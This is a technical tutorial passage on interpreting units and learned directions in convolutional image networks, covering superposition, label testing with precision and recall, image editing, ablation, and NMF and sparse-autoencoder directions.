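The first is that all features are equally common. A clean unit whose feature is present in 14% of images has the same variance as the mixed units, and one with a more common feature ranks above them. This may happen often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. In another toy model that Shi and colleagues review, the features that matter most to the training objective also get their own dimensions. If real networks behave this way, the top of a ranking could contain both clean units for common features and units that many rare features share.

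The result also depends on using values from before the ReLU. Ranking units by values after the ReLU reduces the problem, because negative responses then contribute nothing. For rare features, the relevant sum of squared weights falls from 2.5 to 1.19 for unit 1 and 1.25 for unit 2, compared with 1 for the clean unit. The mixed units still rank higher, but by so little that a small difference in how common the features are could reverse the order.

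The toy model gives every feature a direction of length 1, but real units have partly arbitrary scales, which can move a clean or mixed unit anywhere in the list.

### Units that are active together with the rest of the layer

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) examined a related quantity in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each of the layer's 256 units by how similar its five most activating images were to one another, as measured by a second network trained to recognise images. They also calculated how strongly each unit's response correlated with the average response of the other units.

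Units that tended to be active alongside the others had lower scores. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU. If an input leaves most units at zero, the few active ones have to represent it by themselves, so a unit that is often active alone should respond to something recognisable.

Co-activity is different from variance, because a unit can follow the rest of its layer closely while varying very little, and a unit with high variance may be active mostly on its own. The result supports the idea that units involved in the response to many inputs are more likely to be mixed, as in the toy model. It doesn't show that high-variance units are harder to read. Computing each unit's variance from a table of activations and correlating it with the similarity scores would test this directly.

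The similarity score is a rough substitute for human judgement. Klindt and colleagues compared it with the choices people made in the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. It predicted those choices moderately well in the two earliest of the four layers they compared, reaching up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did less well in later layers, so the rest of their analysis covers an early one. The score is probably higher for units whose top images share colours and textures, so a unit that responded to cars from every angle could score badly.

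#### Directions that score higher than units

Klindt and colleagues also looked for directions that are easier to interpret than single units. They clustered the layer's activation vectors and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than the units with 128, 256 or 512 clusters. Directions made from only the less readable half of the units scored about as well as those made from the more readable half, so units with confusing top images can still carry clear information when read together.

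A simpler experiment added the responses of two units at a time. For most pairs, the sum was harder to read than the more readable unit alone, but for a good fraction it was easier. Adding a second unit improved readability least for units that were already easy to read.

These results are consistent with superposition, as Klindt and colleagues say. But the same gap between directions and units appeared in an untrained network with random weights, which cannot have learned to pack in extra features. The grouping method may explain much of this gap. Even with random weights, images with similar colours produce similar activations in an early layer, so each group will tend to contain images that look alike.

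Training did change what the directions represented. Their responses were easiest to predict from simple properties such as colour before training, and from the image's category afterwards. The study provides good evidence that units are not the most readable directions in this layer, but much weaker evidence about why they are not.

### Other ways a unit can become mixed

#### Features rotated away from the units

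Two features can have perpendicular directions even when each of two units responds to both features. Suppose the directions lie halfway between the unit axes. Unit A responds at 0.71 to both features, while unit B responds at 0.71 to the first and −0.71 to the second. Both units are polysemantic, but the features do not interfere, since 0.71 × A + 0.71 × B recovers the first feature and cancels the second. The layer has as many units as features, so there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that researchers should define superposition by the angles between features rather than by the responses of units.

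Rotation also affects variance differently from superposition. Unit A's squared weights sum to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its variance is p(1 − p), the same as a clean unit's. If the features have unequal variances, such as 3 and 1, both rotated units have a variance of 2. Rotation therefore moves variances towards their average and cannot give a mixed unit a higher variance than every clean unit, whereas superposition can.

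Training is unlikely to rotate a convolutional layer's features completely arbitrarily, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the unit axes from other directions. If the rotation were arbitrary, single units would be no easier to interpret than random directions. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. Network Dissection also found fewer detectors after the axes of a trained layer were rotated. Some groups of features could still be partly rotated, and unit 55 might belong to one of them.

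Top images are not very reliable on this point. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the strongest examples for random directions in a language model looked coherent about as often as those for trained units. Those examples were text, so the result may not apply to photographs, but people are evidently good at finding a pattern in a few strong examples.

#### Features that share a unit by chance

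A unit can also respond to several unrelated features when the layer has enough units to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in work reviewed by Shi and colleagues, studied small models with at least as many units as features. Random starting weights still brought several features close to the same unit, and training with added noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity could keep them there.

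Features could easily end up sharing a unit by chance. If 50 features are each assigned at random to one of 100 units, on average about 61 units will have no feature, 31 will have one and 9 will have two or more. A researcher who found one of those 9 might conclude that the layer had too few units for its features, even though more than half of the units had no feature.

Chance sharing raises variance. Two features that each occur with probability p, with weights of 1 and −1 on the same unit, give it a variance of 2p(1 − p). A high variance rank therefore cannot distinguish chance sharing from superposition.

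#### Features that belong together

Overlapping directions may also reflect a real relation between features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons that features share dimensions. Some share because they rarely or never occur together, so sharing causes little or no interference. Others share because the relation itself is useful, as when a language model places the days of the week around a circle.

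In vision, orientation is an obvious candidate. The pentagon's five features could be lines at orientations 36 degrees apart instead of unrelated things. A line looks the same after half a turn, so the five orientations could be spaced evenly around the circle, 72 degrees apart. Unit 1 would then respond most to one orientation and weakly to its two neighbours, as any orientation detector does. Its responses would be identical to those in the table, but nobody would call it polysemantic, because neighbouring orientations are related. Overlap between directions is therefore not enough to show that a unit responds to unrelated things.

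Neuroscientists have proposed that mixing can also let a simple linear classifier make more distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues that found this effect with neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. A unit in an image network might likewise respond to cats and cars because the combination helps a later layer, whether or not the network has enough units to represent them separately. The published work on unit 55 doesn't rule out this explanation.

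### Evidence from convolutional networks

There is little direct evidence for superposition in convolutional networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists superposition as a core hypothesis of its field. Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured how much of a trained network's polysemanticity each explanation accounts for.

Gorton found additional curve detectors in mixed3b, as we would expect from superposition. But the researcher chooses how many directions a sparse autoencoder returns, so that number is not a count of the network's features.

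Gorton and Lewis studied superposition through adversarial examples in 2025. If many features overlap slightly with one target feature, an attacker can change each of them a little so that the effects add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1. Raising each by only 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the target's reading, which may be enough to overcome its bias. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. In toy models as well, Gorton and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

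For a real convolutional network, ResNet-18, Shi and colleagues had to measure superposition indirectly. At the same sparsity, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations with less error when the network was more robust. This fits the idea that robust networks have less superposition. But robust training could make activations simpler in other ways, and Shi and colleagues note that these remain untested.

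In 2025, Bereska and colleagues used a different measure and found a less consistent effect. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's directions. Training for robustness increased this number for simple tasks in high-capacity networks, and reduced it for complex tasks or limited capacity. Both studies estimate the number of features indirectly, in different ways, so neither settles whether robustness comes from less superposition.

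Kong and colleagues (2026) split units into sub-units with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On artificial true-or-false tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where units had many features to share. It also improved convolutional networks.

If features collide because there are too few units, adding units should help, so the higher accuracy after splitting units is what superposition would lead us to expect. Splitting units is an intervention, which makes the result more informative than a correlation. However, splitting them at random worked nearly as well as the main method. Superposition could explain this, because even a random split gives each sub-unit fewer features to handle, but wide, sparsely connected layers may also be better for some unrelated reason. The convolutional result alone can't distinguish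 these explanations, since higher accuracy doesn't show what happened to the features.

These studies make superposition plausible in convolutional networks, mainly because its conditions are easy to meet. They do not show that superposition is the usual reason a unit responds to unrelated things, or that it explains unit 55.

### What would distinguish the explanations

The explanations disagree about the number of features in the layer and the angles between them.

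| Explanation of a mixed unit | Features in the layer | Directions of the features | Variance before the ReLU, in the toy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More than there are units | Overlapping | 2.5p(1 − p) |
| Rotation | No more than there are units | Perpendicular | p(1 − p) |
| Sharing by chance | No more than there are units | Overlapping | 2p(1 − p) |

The angle between two features is hard to measure accurately. To estimate the direction for cats, a researcher could subtract the layer's average activation vector from its average over cat photographs, and then do the same for cars. If both directions have length 1 and share only unit 55, which contributes 0.3 to each, they are about 85 degrees apart. A small error in either estimate would hide the 5-degree difference from a right angle. The average for car photographs also includes the layer's response to roads, which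 makes the error larger.

Counting features gives stronger evidence of superposition. In a layer of 256 units, one would have to recover more than 256 features from the activations, each of them accurately on new photographs. The features would also have to vary independently. For example, "cat or dog" can be read from a layer that represents cats and dogs, but it doesn't count as a third feature because it is the sum of the other two.

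A count based on linear readouts could miss features in superposition, such as the cat and the car that share one unit. A more flexible readout may overcount by computing properties that the network itself does not use, so the count also needs evidence that removing a feature changes the network's output. Klindt and colleagues' results show that an untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline.

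Researchers could avoid the problem of unknown features by training small convolutional networks on artificial images. Suppose each of 40 shapes appears in 5% of the images, independently of the others, and the network has to identify which shapes are present. A layer with 10 units must use some units for more than one shape. With 160 units this is no longer necessary, so any polysemantic units must have a cause other than a shortage of units.

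Repeating the training from different starting weights would then help to identify the cause of the sharing. If it is due to chance, the pairs of shapes that share a unit should change from run to run. The researchers could also make some pairs of shapes never appear together. Under superposition, those pairs should share units more often than other pairs, because shapes that never appear together don't interfere with each other. Chance should produce no such difference.

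For a network trained on photographs, the corresponding experiment is to widen a layer. As AlexNet's conv5 was widened, the number of unique detectors eventually levelled off. That could mean the layer had enough units for its features, or only that the list had no labels for any further ones. Counting the units in each version that respond to two unrelated things would be more informative, but requires a reliable way to tell what a unit responds to.

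## Testing a reading of a unit

Suppose all nine top patches of a unit show dog fur. Anyone who then calls it a "dog fur" unit is making a claim about thousands of other images, namely that the unit responds when they contain fur and stays inactive when they don't. The nine patches can't test that claim, because they suggested it in the first place. A fuller check has five steps:

1. Write the label down before looking at any more images.
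2. Use the label to predict the unit's response to new images, then compare the predictions with the real activations.
3. Choose the new images from the unit's whole activation range, including images that leave it at zero.
4. Edit images to remove the fur or add it, and measure how the activation changes.
5. Ablate the unit and see whether the network gets worse at recognising furry things.

### A label that can fail

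The label "dog fur" is vague enough to fit almost any result. If a cat activates the unit, the researcher can decide that any fur counts, and if a short-haired dog doesn't, they can decide that a smooth coat isn't really fur. A more precise label settles such cases in advance, for example "long fur on any animal, in any colour and at any position, but not grass, carpet or wool". The exclusions matter most, because a wrong label is most likely to fail on things that look similar to what it describes.

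It also helps to split the images at the start, collecting the top patches from one half and testing on the other. Whoever decides if a test image contains fur should not see the unit's activation on that image. Nick Cammarata followed this rule when he sorted images of curves by hand. A researcher who revises the label after a failed test needs fresh images for the next test.

### Precision and recall

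Suppose the test set has 50,000 images. The unit is active on 2,000 of them, 3,000 contain fur, and 600 are in both groups. Two fractions summarise how well the label fits:

precision = active images with fur ÷ all active images = 600 ÷ 2,000 = 30%

recall = active images with fur ÷ all images with fur = 600 ÷ 3,000 = 20%

Of the images that activate the unit, 70% contain no fur, and 80% of the images with fur leave it inactive. The label "fur" fits the top patches but doesn't describe the unit's overall behavior. It is still informative, because fur appears in 30% of the images that activate the unit and in only 6% of all the images.

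Overall accuracy would hide the failure. Predictions based on the label are right for 92% of the images, mostly because the unit is usually inactive and fur is usually absent. Always predicting "inactive" would give 96% accuracy.

If fur were equally common at every level of activation, the chance of nine fur patches in a row would be 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. The fur must therefore be concentrated among the strongest responses, for instance like this:

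| Activation | Images | Images with fur | Share with fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| 6 to 8 | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 4 to 6 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 2 to 4 | 600 | 150 | 25% |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 800 | 82 | 10% |
| 0 | 48,000 | 2,400 | 5% |

The narrower claim that a response above 6 usually means fur is true, and it may be all that someone needs. Counting only activations above 6 raises precision to 84%, although recall falls to under 6%. Fur also does better at explaining why the unit ranks high in variance. If the middle of each range is taken as its typical value, images with fur contribute 59% of the unit's mean square, which is close to its variance here.

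The images that don't fit the label are the most useful for improving it. If the 1,400 active images without fur show hay, wool and long grass, the unit probably responds to fine, hairy textures in general. If they show cars, the unit may be polysemantic. The 2,400 furry images that don't activate the unit might also have something in common, such as short hair, or other units may respond to them instead.

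### Sampling the whole range

Few researchers can label 50,000 images by hand. A random sample of 100 active images from the table would include only two or three with activations above 8, so it is better to take 20 from each of the five active ranges. About 52 of these 100 images would contain fur, but 52% overstates the precision because the sample overrepresents strong responses. Weighting each range by its true number of images gives an estimate of about 30%.

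Measuring recall requires a different sample. Only one in twenty images with zero activation contains fur, so searching those images for fur is slow. The researcher can instead take 100 images with fur, chosen without looking at the unit's activations, and count how many activate the unit. In this example, about 20 would.

### How much the strongest responses matter

A defender of top patches could reply that weak responses don't matter much to the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50. They set each unit to zero in turn and recorded the changes on every ImageNet validation image in accuracy and in loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct category a lower probability. The unit's impact on an image is the average of the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total. They then ordered the images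 by the unit's activation and computed

share from the top images = sum of |impact| over the top images ÷ sum of |impact| over all images

| Images with the strongest responses | All layers | First convolution | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 55% | 85% |

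An image in the top 100 has nearly eight times the impact of an average one, but there are so few of these images that together they account for only 1.5% of the total impact. Even a perfect explanation of a unit's top patches would leave almost all of the unit's effect on the network unexplained.

The figures may make strong responses look less important than they are. Setting a unit to zero removes any constant amount it adds to every image. A unit that always has the value 50 would affect all images roughly alike, so the top 10% of its responses would account for about 10% of its impact, even though nothing in the images causes the response. Fixing units at their means instead of zero would exclude this constant contribution. Summing absolute values also lets many tiny changes, some helpful and some harmful, add up to a large total. Neither problem seems large enough that correcting it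 would raise the 1.5% to most of the effect.

To see what a unit responds to at different strengths, Oikarinen and Weng divided the range between zero and its maximum into eight equally wide parts and plotted which categories appeared in each. One unit in the last block, number 140, responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds at different strengths. Unit 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A reader of its top patches would miss the dogs completely. (ImageNet has a category for dog sleds, so the two roles may be less unrelated than they look. Testing the unit on dogs indoors would help to settle that.)

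### A unit as a weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng propose replacing the single label with a short sum:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

A person or a model estimates each P, the probability that the image contains the concept. For the snow unit, the sum starts with 2.78 × P(snowmobile) + 2.60 × P(ski) + 1.97 × P(sled). An image that certainly shows skis and no snowmobile, and has an even chance of showing a sled, gets 2.60 + 0.99 = 3.59 from these terms.

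The automatic version uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, to estimate the probabilities for thousands of words. It then chooses up to ten concepts and their weights to minimise the squared error on 70% of the images. Because the fit covers all these images, moderate responses count as well as strong ones.

For the test, Oikarinen and Weng set aside another 20% of the images, or 10,000 for ImageNet. They use a different SigLIP model to estimate which concepts each image contains, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In ResNet-50's last block, the sums score 0.38 on average and Network Dissection's labels score 0.12. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance in a unit's activations.

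A harder test feeds the predicted values into the network in place of the real ones:

score = 1 − (change in loss with predicted values ÷ change in loss with the unit fixed at its mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. The sums averaged 0.07 and the best of the older methods averaged 0.02, so even the sums were little more useful to the network than always predicting the mean.

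Some of the shortfall comes from describing the unit as a plain sum of concepts. A sum can't represent a unit that responds to dogs only when they are on snow, unless "dog on snow" is itself one of the concepts. It also leaves out where in the image the response occurs, which matters more in earlier layers.

### Different labels for different ranges

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, instead label each part of a unit's activation range separately. They sort the unit's nonzero activations into five groups of similar values. For each group, they search for the combination of three concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "and not", whose labelled regions best overlap the places where the unit's activations fall in that group.

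In the last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the lowest activation range had an uninformative label, such as "black or blue or grey", for 93% of the units examined. The share was 37% for the next range and 1% or less for the upper three. Untrained networks produced the same sort of label, so La Rosa and colleagues treat these labels as defaults that the search returns when activations are random.

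This is compatible with the finding that weak responses account for much of a unit's effect, because a weak response can change the network's output without following any concept that people have a word for. But a researcher with limited time should probably start with the moderate responses, because the very weak ones may have no label to find.

Above the lowest activation ranges, many units become more specific as activation rises. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units respond to different subjects in different ranges, such as unit 368, whose labels include windmills, closets and amusement parks. A label based only on the top patches would be too narrow for unit 455 and would leave out whole kinds of input for unit 368.

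La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of 128 randomly chosen units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that used only the highest activations had found 31%. The rise is less dramatic than it looks, because labelling five ranges gives five chances to find unrelated concepts. If each range independently had a 31% chance, 84% of units would have at least one such range. The judgement is also subjective, as La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge.

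They also report a version of precision and recall for Network Dissection's labels on units from this layer. On average, only 14% of the images with responses in the top range had the labelled concept where the unit responded. The unit responded to the concept in 58% of the images that contained it. The precision is lower than for the constructed fur unit, even though it counts only the strongest responses. Gaps in the list of concepts may explain some of the misses.

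### Asking people about more than the top images

The studies so far rely on models or existing labels to decide what an image contains. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, asked people instead. They scored each label proposed for a unit by how well the unit's activation correlated with the presence of what the label describes. Cost was a difficulty, since paying crowd workers to mark 50,000 images for one label on one unit comes to about $600.

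The test needs fewer images if SigLIP is used to predict which ones would contribute most to the correlation and those are shown more often. A correction then adjusts for the uneven sampling, so an image with five times the usual chance of selection counts one fifth as much.

The workers also made mistakes, at an estimated rate of 23%. With the fur example, one such worker would correctly mark 2,310 of the 3,000 images with fur but also 10,810 of the 47,000 without it, so only 18% of the marks would be right. Taking a majority vote of three workers helps less than one might think. If 5% of images contain fur and two of three workers say that an image does, the probability that they are right is

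0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 ÷ (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) = 15%

A majority vote would count this image as fur, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues use the probability itself. With both changes, the same accuracy costs about one-fortieth as much.

The main study covered 100 units in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer. Five automatic methods each labeled every unit, which gave 1,000 pairs of unit and label. Three people judged each of 180 images per pair, at a total cost of $2,160. The linear method did best even when its sum was reduced to a single concept, probably because it was the only method fitted to the whole activation range. Two methods that use large language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler ones. Their descriptions tended to be too specific because these methods focused on the strongest responses.

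The best method's average correlation was only about 0.2. That is roughly as good as the fur label, which has 30% precision, 20% recall and a correlation of 0.21 with its unit when both are counted as present or absent. Noise in the ratings may have lowered the scores, and some units did much better than the average.

The low scores are more certain than the ranking of methods. The main scores combine people's answers with SigLIP's estimates, and SigLIP also helped to choose the concepts for the linear method. Without those estimates, the linear method's lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, is not statistically significant. The 2025 version of *Beyond Top Activations*, which used half as many images per unit and two raters, also ranked the linear method first.

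A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the unit has no simple description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that tests based on written explanations make the two hard to separate. They were writing about directions from sparse autoencoders, but the same problem applies to units. If several people and methods fail to find a good label, the more likely explanation is that the unit has no simple description.

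### Editing the image

Photographs alone may never show which of two things a unit responds to if the two nearly always appear together, like the bird and its branch. La Rosa and colleagues give the example of a unit that might respond to any plane or only to planes in the sky. Replacing the sky with grass and checking whether the unit still responds would show which.

Suppose the fur unit has an activation of 8 on an image. If blurring the fur lowers the activation to 2, while blurring an equally large piece of background lowers it only to 7, the unit depends mostly on the fur. Pasting fur onto a sofa tests whether fur alone is enough. Pasting also creates new edges, so the test should be repeated with carpet cut to the same outline. Photographs are the best starting point because an image made by activation maximization can drive a unit in ways that photographs don't.

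La Rosa and colleagues automatically hide everything except the labelled thing, then compute the cosine similarity between the unit's values before and after, within the area where it had responded. For Network Dissection's labels, the average was 0.62, where 1 means an unchanged pattern. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so the raw activation should be checked as well. If the values at two positions fall from 8 and 4 to 2 and 1, the similarity is still 1 although the response has dropped by three quarters.

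#### The unit that looked like a cat detector

In their 2020 survey of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues describe unit 372 in mixed3b, which appears to detect left-oriented whiskers. Network Dissection mistakenly matched the unit best to cats because whiskers lie on cats, so the unit's strong responses overlap with the region labelled "cat".

Precision might not reveal that a unit read as a cat detector responds to whiskers instead. If nearly all the whiskers in the test set belong to cats, most images that activate the unit will contain a cat. Low recall would hint at the mistake, because the unit should stay inactive when a cat is seen from behind.

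Editing the image gives a clearer answer. A researcher could cut out a patch the size of the unit's receptive field, containing whiskers that point left, and mirror it. The mirrored patch shows just as much of the cat, but a detector for left-oriented whiskers should respond to it much less. (Mirroring a whole face wouldn't test this, because a face has whiskers on both sides.) Painting out the whiskers should also lower the response, and a few thin lines fanning to the left on a plain background might be enough to raise it. If the lines raise the response as much as a cat's face does, even "whiskers" is too specific a reading of the unit.

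### What ablation adds

Predictions and edits test what activates a unit, while ablation tests what the rest of the network uses it for. The unit's label still suggests what effect ablation should have. For example, removing a fur unit should harm the recognition of long-haired dogs more than that of lorries.

Dog breeds are easy to confuse, so removing almost any unit might reduce accuracy on them more than on lorries. Suppose accuracy falls by 3 percentage points on long-haired dogs and by 0.1 on lorries. If removing other units from the same layer has about the same effect, the result is weak evidence that the unit responds to fur. A drop much larger than those for 20 randomly chosen units would support the label.

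If ablating a unit doesn't lower accuracy, the reading of that unit may still be correct, because other units may carry the same information. It is also hard to use ablation to distinguish a response to a feature from a response to the object it belongs to. Removing a unit that responds to whiskers would probably harm the recognition of cats, which is also what someone who had mislabeled it as a cat unit would expect.

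### Signs that a label is wrong

| Sign | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The label keeps stretching to fit new images | It is too vague to fail | Write it down with exclusions, then use unseen images |
| Many active images lack the labelled thing | The label is too narrow, or the unit is polysemantic | Measure precision across the whole activation range |
| The labelled thing often leaves the unit inactive | The label is too broad, or other units share the work | Measure recall on images chosen without looking at the unit |
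| Moderate responses show something else | The label covers only the strongest responses | Label each range separately, or fit a weighted sum |
| An untrained network gets the same label | The method has fallen back on a default | Run it on an untrained copy of the network |
| The labelled thing always appears with the same object or background | The label may name the wrong one | Remove each in turn, then add each alone |
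| An early or middle unit has the name of a whole object | The unit may respond to a part | Crop, mirror or paint out the parts |
| Ablation harms the expected categories | Those categories may be easy to harm | Ablate randomly chosen units from the same layer |

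## Reading directions instead of single units

If no label for a unit passes testing, the network may represent the feature as a direction that combines several units, each of which looks mixed when read alone. A direction has a value at every position of every image, so a researcher can collect its top patches and test a label for it just as for a unit. But AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units and an unlimited number of directions, so a researcher needs a way to choose directions and a reason to expect them to be easier to label than units.

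### Why the unit axes might be special

The best argument for reading single units is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately. Suppose a layer represents cats and cars, each with a strength of 0 or 1. If each has its own unit, the ReLU leaves both values unchanged. If the features are instead rotated by 45 degrees, unit A carries 0.71 × (cat + car) and unit B carries 0.71 × (cat − car). For a car alone, A is 0.71 and B is −0.71, which the ReLU sets to zero. Reading the two features back then gives 0.5 for each, instead of 0 for the cat and 1 for the car.

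A large enough bias would keep both units positive and avoid the damage. But the ReLU would then leave these units unchanged, and without its effect a layer can compute only weighted sums. Training therefore has some tendency to align features with units, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Random directions and the rotation experiment

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of high-level units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, individual units are no more readable than almost any other direction. Zhou and colleagues tested this in their 2017 work on Network Dissection. They reasoned that if all directions are equally readable, rotating a layer's axes should change which concepts the axes match but not how many.

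One experiment took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and replaced the unit axes with random axes that were still perpendicular to each other. The new axes came from a 256 × 256 table of normally distributed random numbers, whose columns were made perpendicular one after another. Each new axis is a weighted sum of all the units, with weights typically about 1/16 in size. Network Dissection was then run on the new axes, and the number of different concepts that matched at least one axis was 80% lower than for the original units.

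Under partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the axes turned further. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the Places365 network, which had more to begin with.

The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it by adjusting its weights. To check that a network can also learn from rotated values, Zhou and colleagues froze the Places365 network up to pool5 and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. Rotation can therefore make a layer much harder to read while leaving it about as useful to the network.

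The conflict with the 2013 finding may come from how each study judged a direction. In the 2017 experiment, the top patches for one randomly rotated axis all showed heads, but the axis matched labelled heads across the whole dataset less well than the best single unit did. Judged by its top patches alone, this random direction would have looked like a good head detector.

The experiment is strong evidence that units match concepts better than random directions do, at least for the concepts on Network Dissection's list, but it doesn't show that units are the best directions available. A random direction blends all 256 units, so it is a weak comparison, and a direction fitted to the layer's activations might do much better.

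### Fitting directions to a layer's activations

Principal components are one such set of directions, and Dey and colleagues found that they summarise AlexNet's layers with far fewer axes than units do. But principal components must be perpendicular and can't outnumber the units. Dictionary learning drops both requirements and finds directions that can be combined, usually only a few at a time, to rebuild each activation vector.

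#### Non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) starts from a table A of activations after the ReLU, with one row per image or position and one column per unit. It approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ Z × Dᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D

Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z lists how much of each direction goes into one activation vector. The algorithm adjusts D and Z to minimize the sum of squared errors. The researcher chooses the number of directions.

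Suppose a layer has three units and the fit returns the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). A patch with activations (4, 3, 2) is twice the first direction plus the second. The middle unit has a nonzero weight in both directions, so on its own it may seem to respond to several things, even though each direction could represent just one.

Since no entry can be negative, directions cannot cancel each other, which suits a ReLU layer because its outputs are never negative either. PCA, by contrast, can give directions with negative entries. For two positively correlated units, the smaller principal component is roughly (0.71, −0.71), which a ReLU layer cannot output. The constraint also tends to leave many entries of Z and D at exactly zero.

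#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that Gorton and others train on the activations of a larger one. It rebuilds each activation vector as

activation vector ≈ b + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

where b is a fixed vector, each d is a direction, and each f says how strongly that direction is present. In the common form, the autoencoder computes each f from the layer's units with a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU. Training reduces

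squared reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Sparsity matters because there are usually more directions than units, so many combinations of directions rebuild the same vector perfectly. For example, with two units and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (1, 1) is either the sum of the first two directions, with a penalty of 2λ, or 1.41 times the third, with a penalty of 1.41λ, so the penalty favours using the single direction.

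That helps if the diagonal stands for one thing. But if the other two directions stand for a bird and a branch that usually appear together, the sparsity penalty may favour a direction for "bird on a branch", because it is based on a guess about how the network stores features that can be wrong.

The penalty also pulls every f below its correct value. For a single direction of length 1 that is present at strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at f = 0.9, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature by 10%. Top-k autoencoders avoid this bias by keeping a fixed number of the largest f values and setting the rest to zero. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a top-k autoencoder with 8,192 directions, trained on ImageNet.

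The scale of a direction is arbitrary, as it is for a unit. Doubling d and halving f rebuilds the same vector with half the penalty, so an autoencoder could lower the penalty just by making its directions very long. Gorton prevents this by multiplying each f by the length of its direction. Ranking learned directions by variance requires a similar correction.

#### From a direction to its top patches

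The values of f at all positions in an image form an activation map for that direction. A researcher can then find the highest values over many images, crop the receptive field for each, and proceed as they would for a single unit.

Activation maximization also works, with the activation vector's projection onto the direction as the objective. However, a vector can have a high projection without pointing closely along the direction. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) has a projection of 5, while (10, 0) has a projection of 6 despite having no activity in the second unit. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore multiplies the projection by a power of the cosine similarity between the vector and the direction. With a power of 2, the first vector still scores 5 because its cosine similarity is 1, and the second scores 6 × 0.6² = 2.16.

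### What people can read from learned directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared units with NMF directions by asking people to recognise what each responds to. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully.

Each experiment covered 80 units from one network, including ResNet-50 units from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. For each unit, Colin and colleagues collected the 300 images that activated it most and fitted ten NMF directions to the whole layer's activations on those images. They then paired the unit with the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. This direction described at least part of what activated the unit.

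The task closely followed the one in the 2023 study. In each of 40 trials, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine contrasting images, and chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Each participant's trials covered only units or only directions.

The first experiment used the least activating images as the contrast, as Borowski and Zimmermann had done, so participants could again answer by elimination. For instance, they could reject a new image of a monkey because the contrasting images included many monkeys. In the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from broader related categories where necessary.

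| Experiment | Network | Correct with units | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, original contrast | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, matched categories | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions did better in all three, and the gap was largest in the better-controlled task. In experiment II, participants scored 26.2 percentage points above chance with units and 35.1 with directions, an improvement of about a third.

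The advantage of directions over units grew with depth. Accuracy with directions rose towards the later layers, with a correlation between depth and accuracy of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. This fits the earlier evidence that first-layer units are simple enough to read individually.

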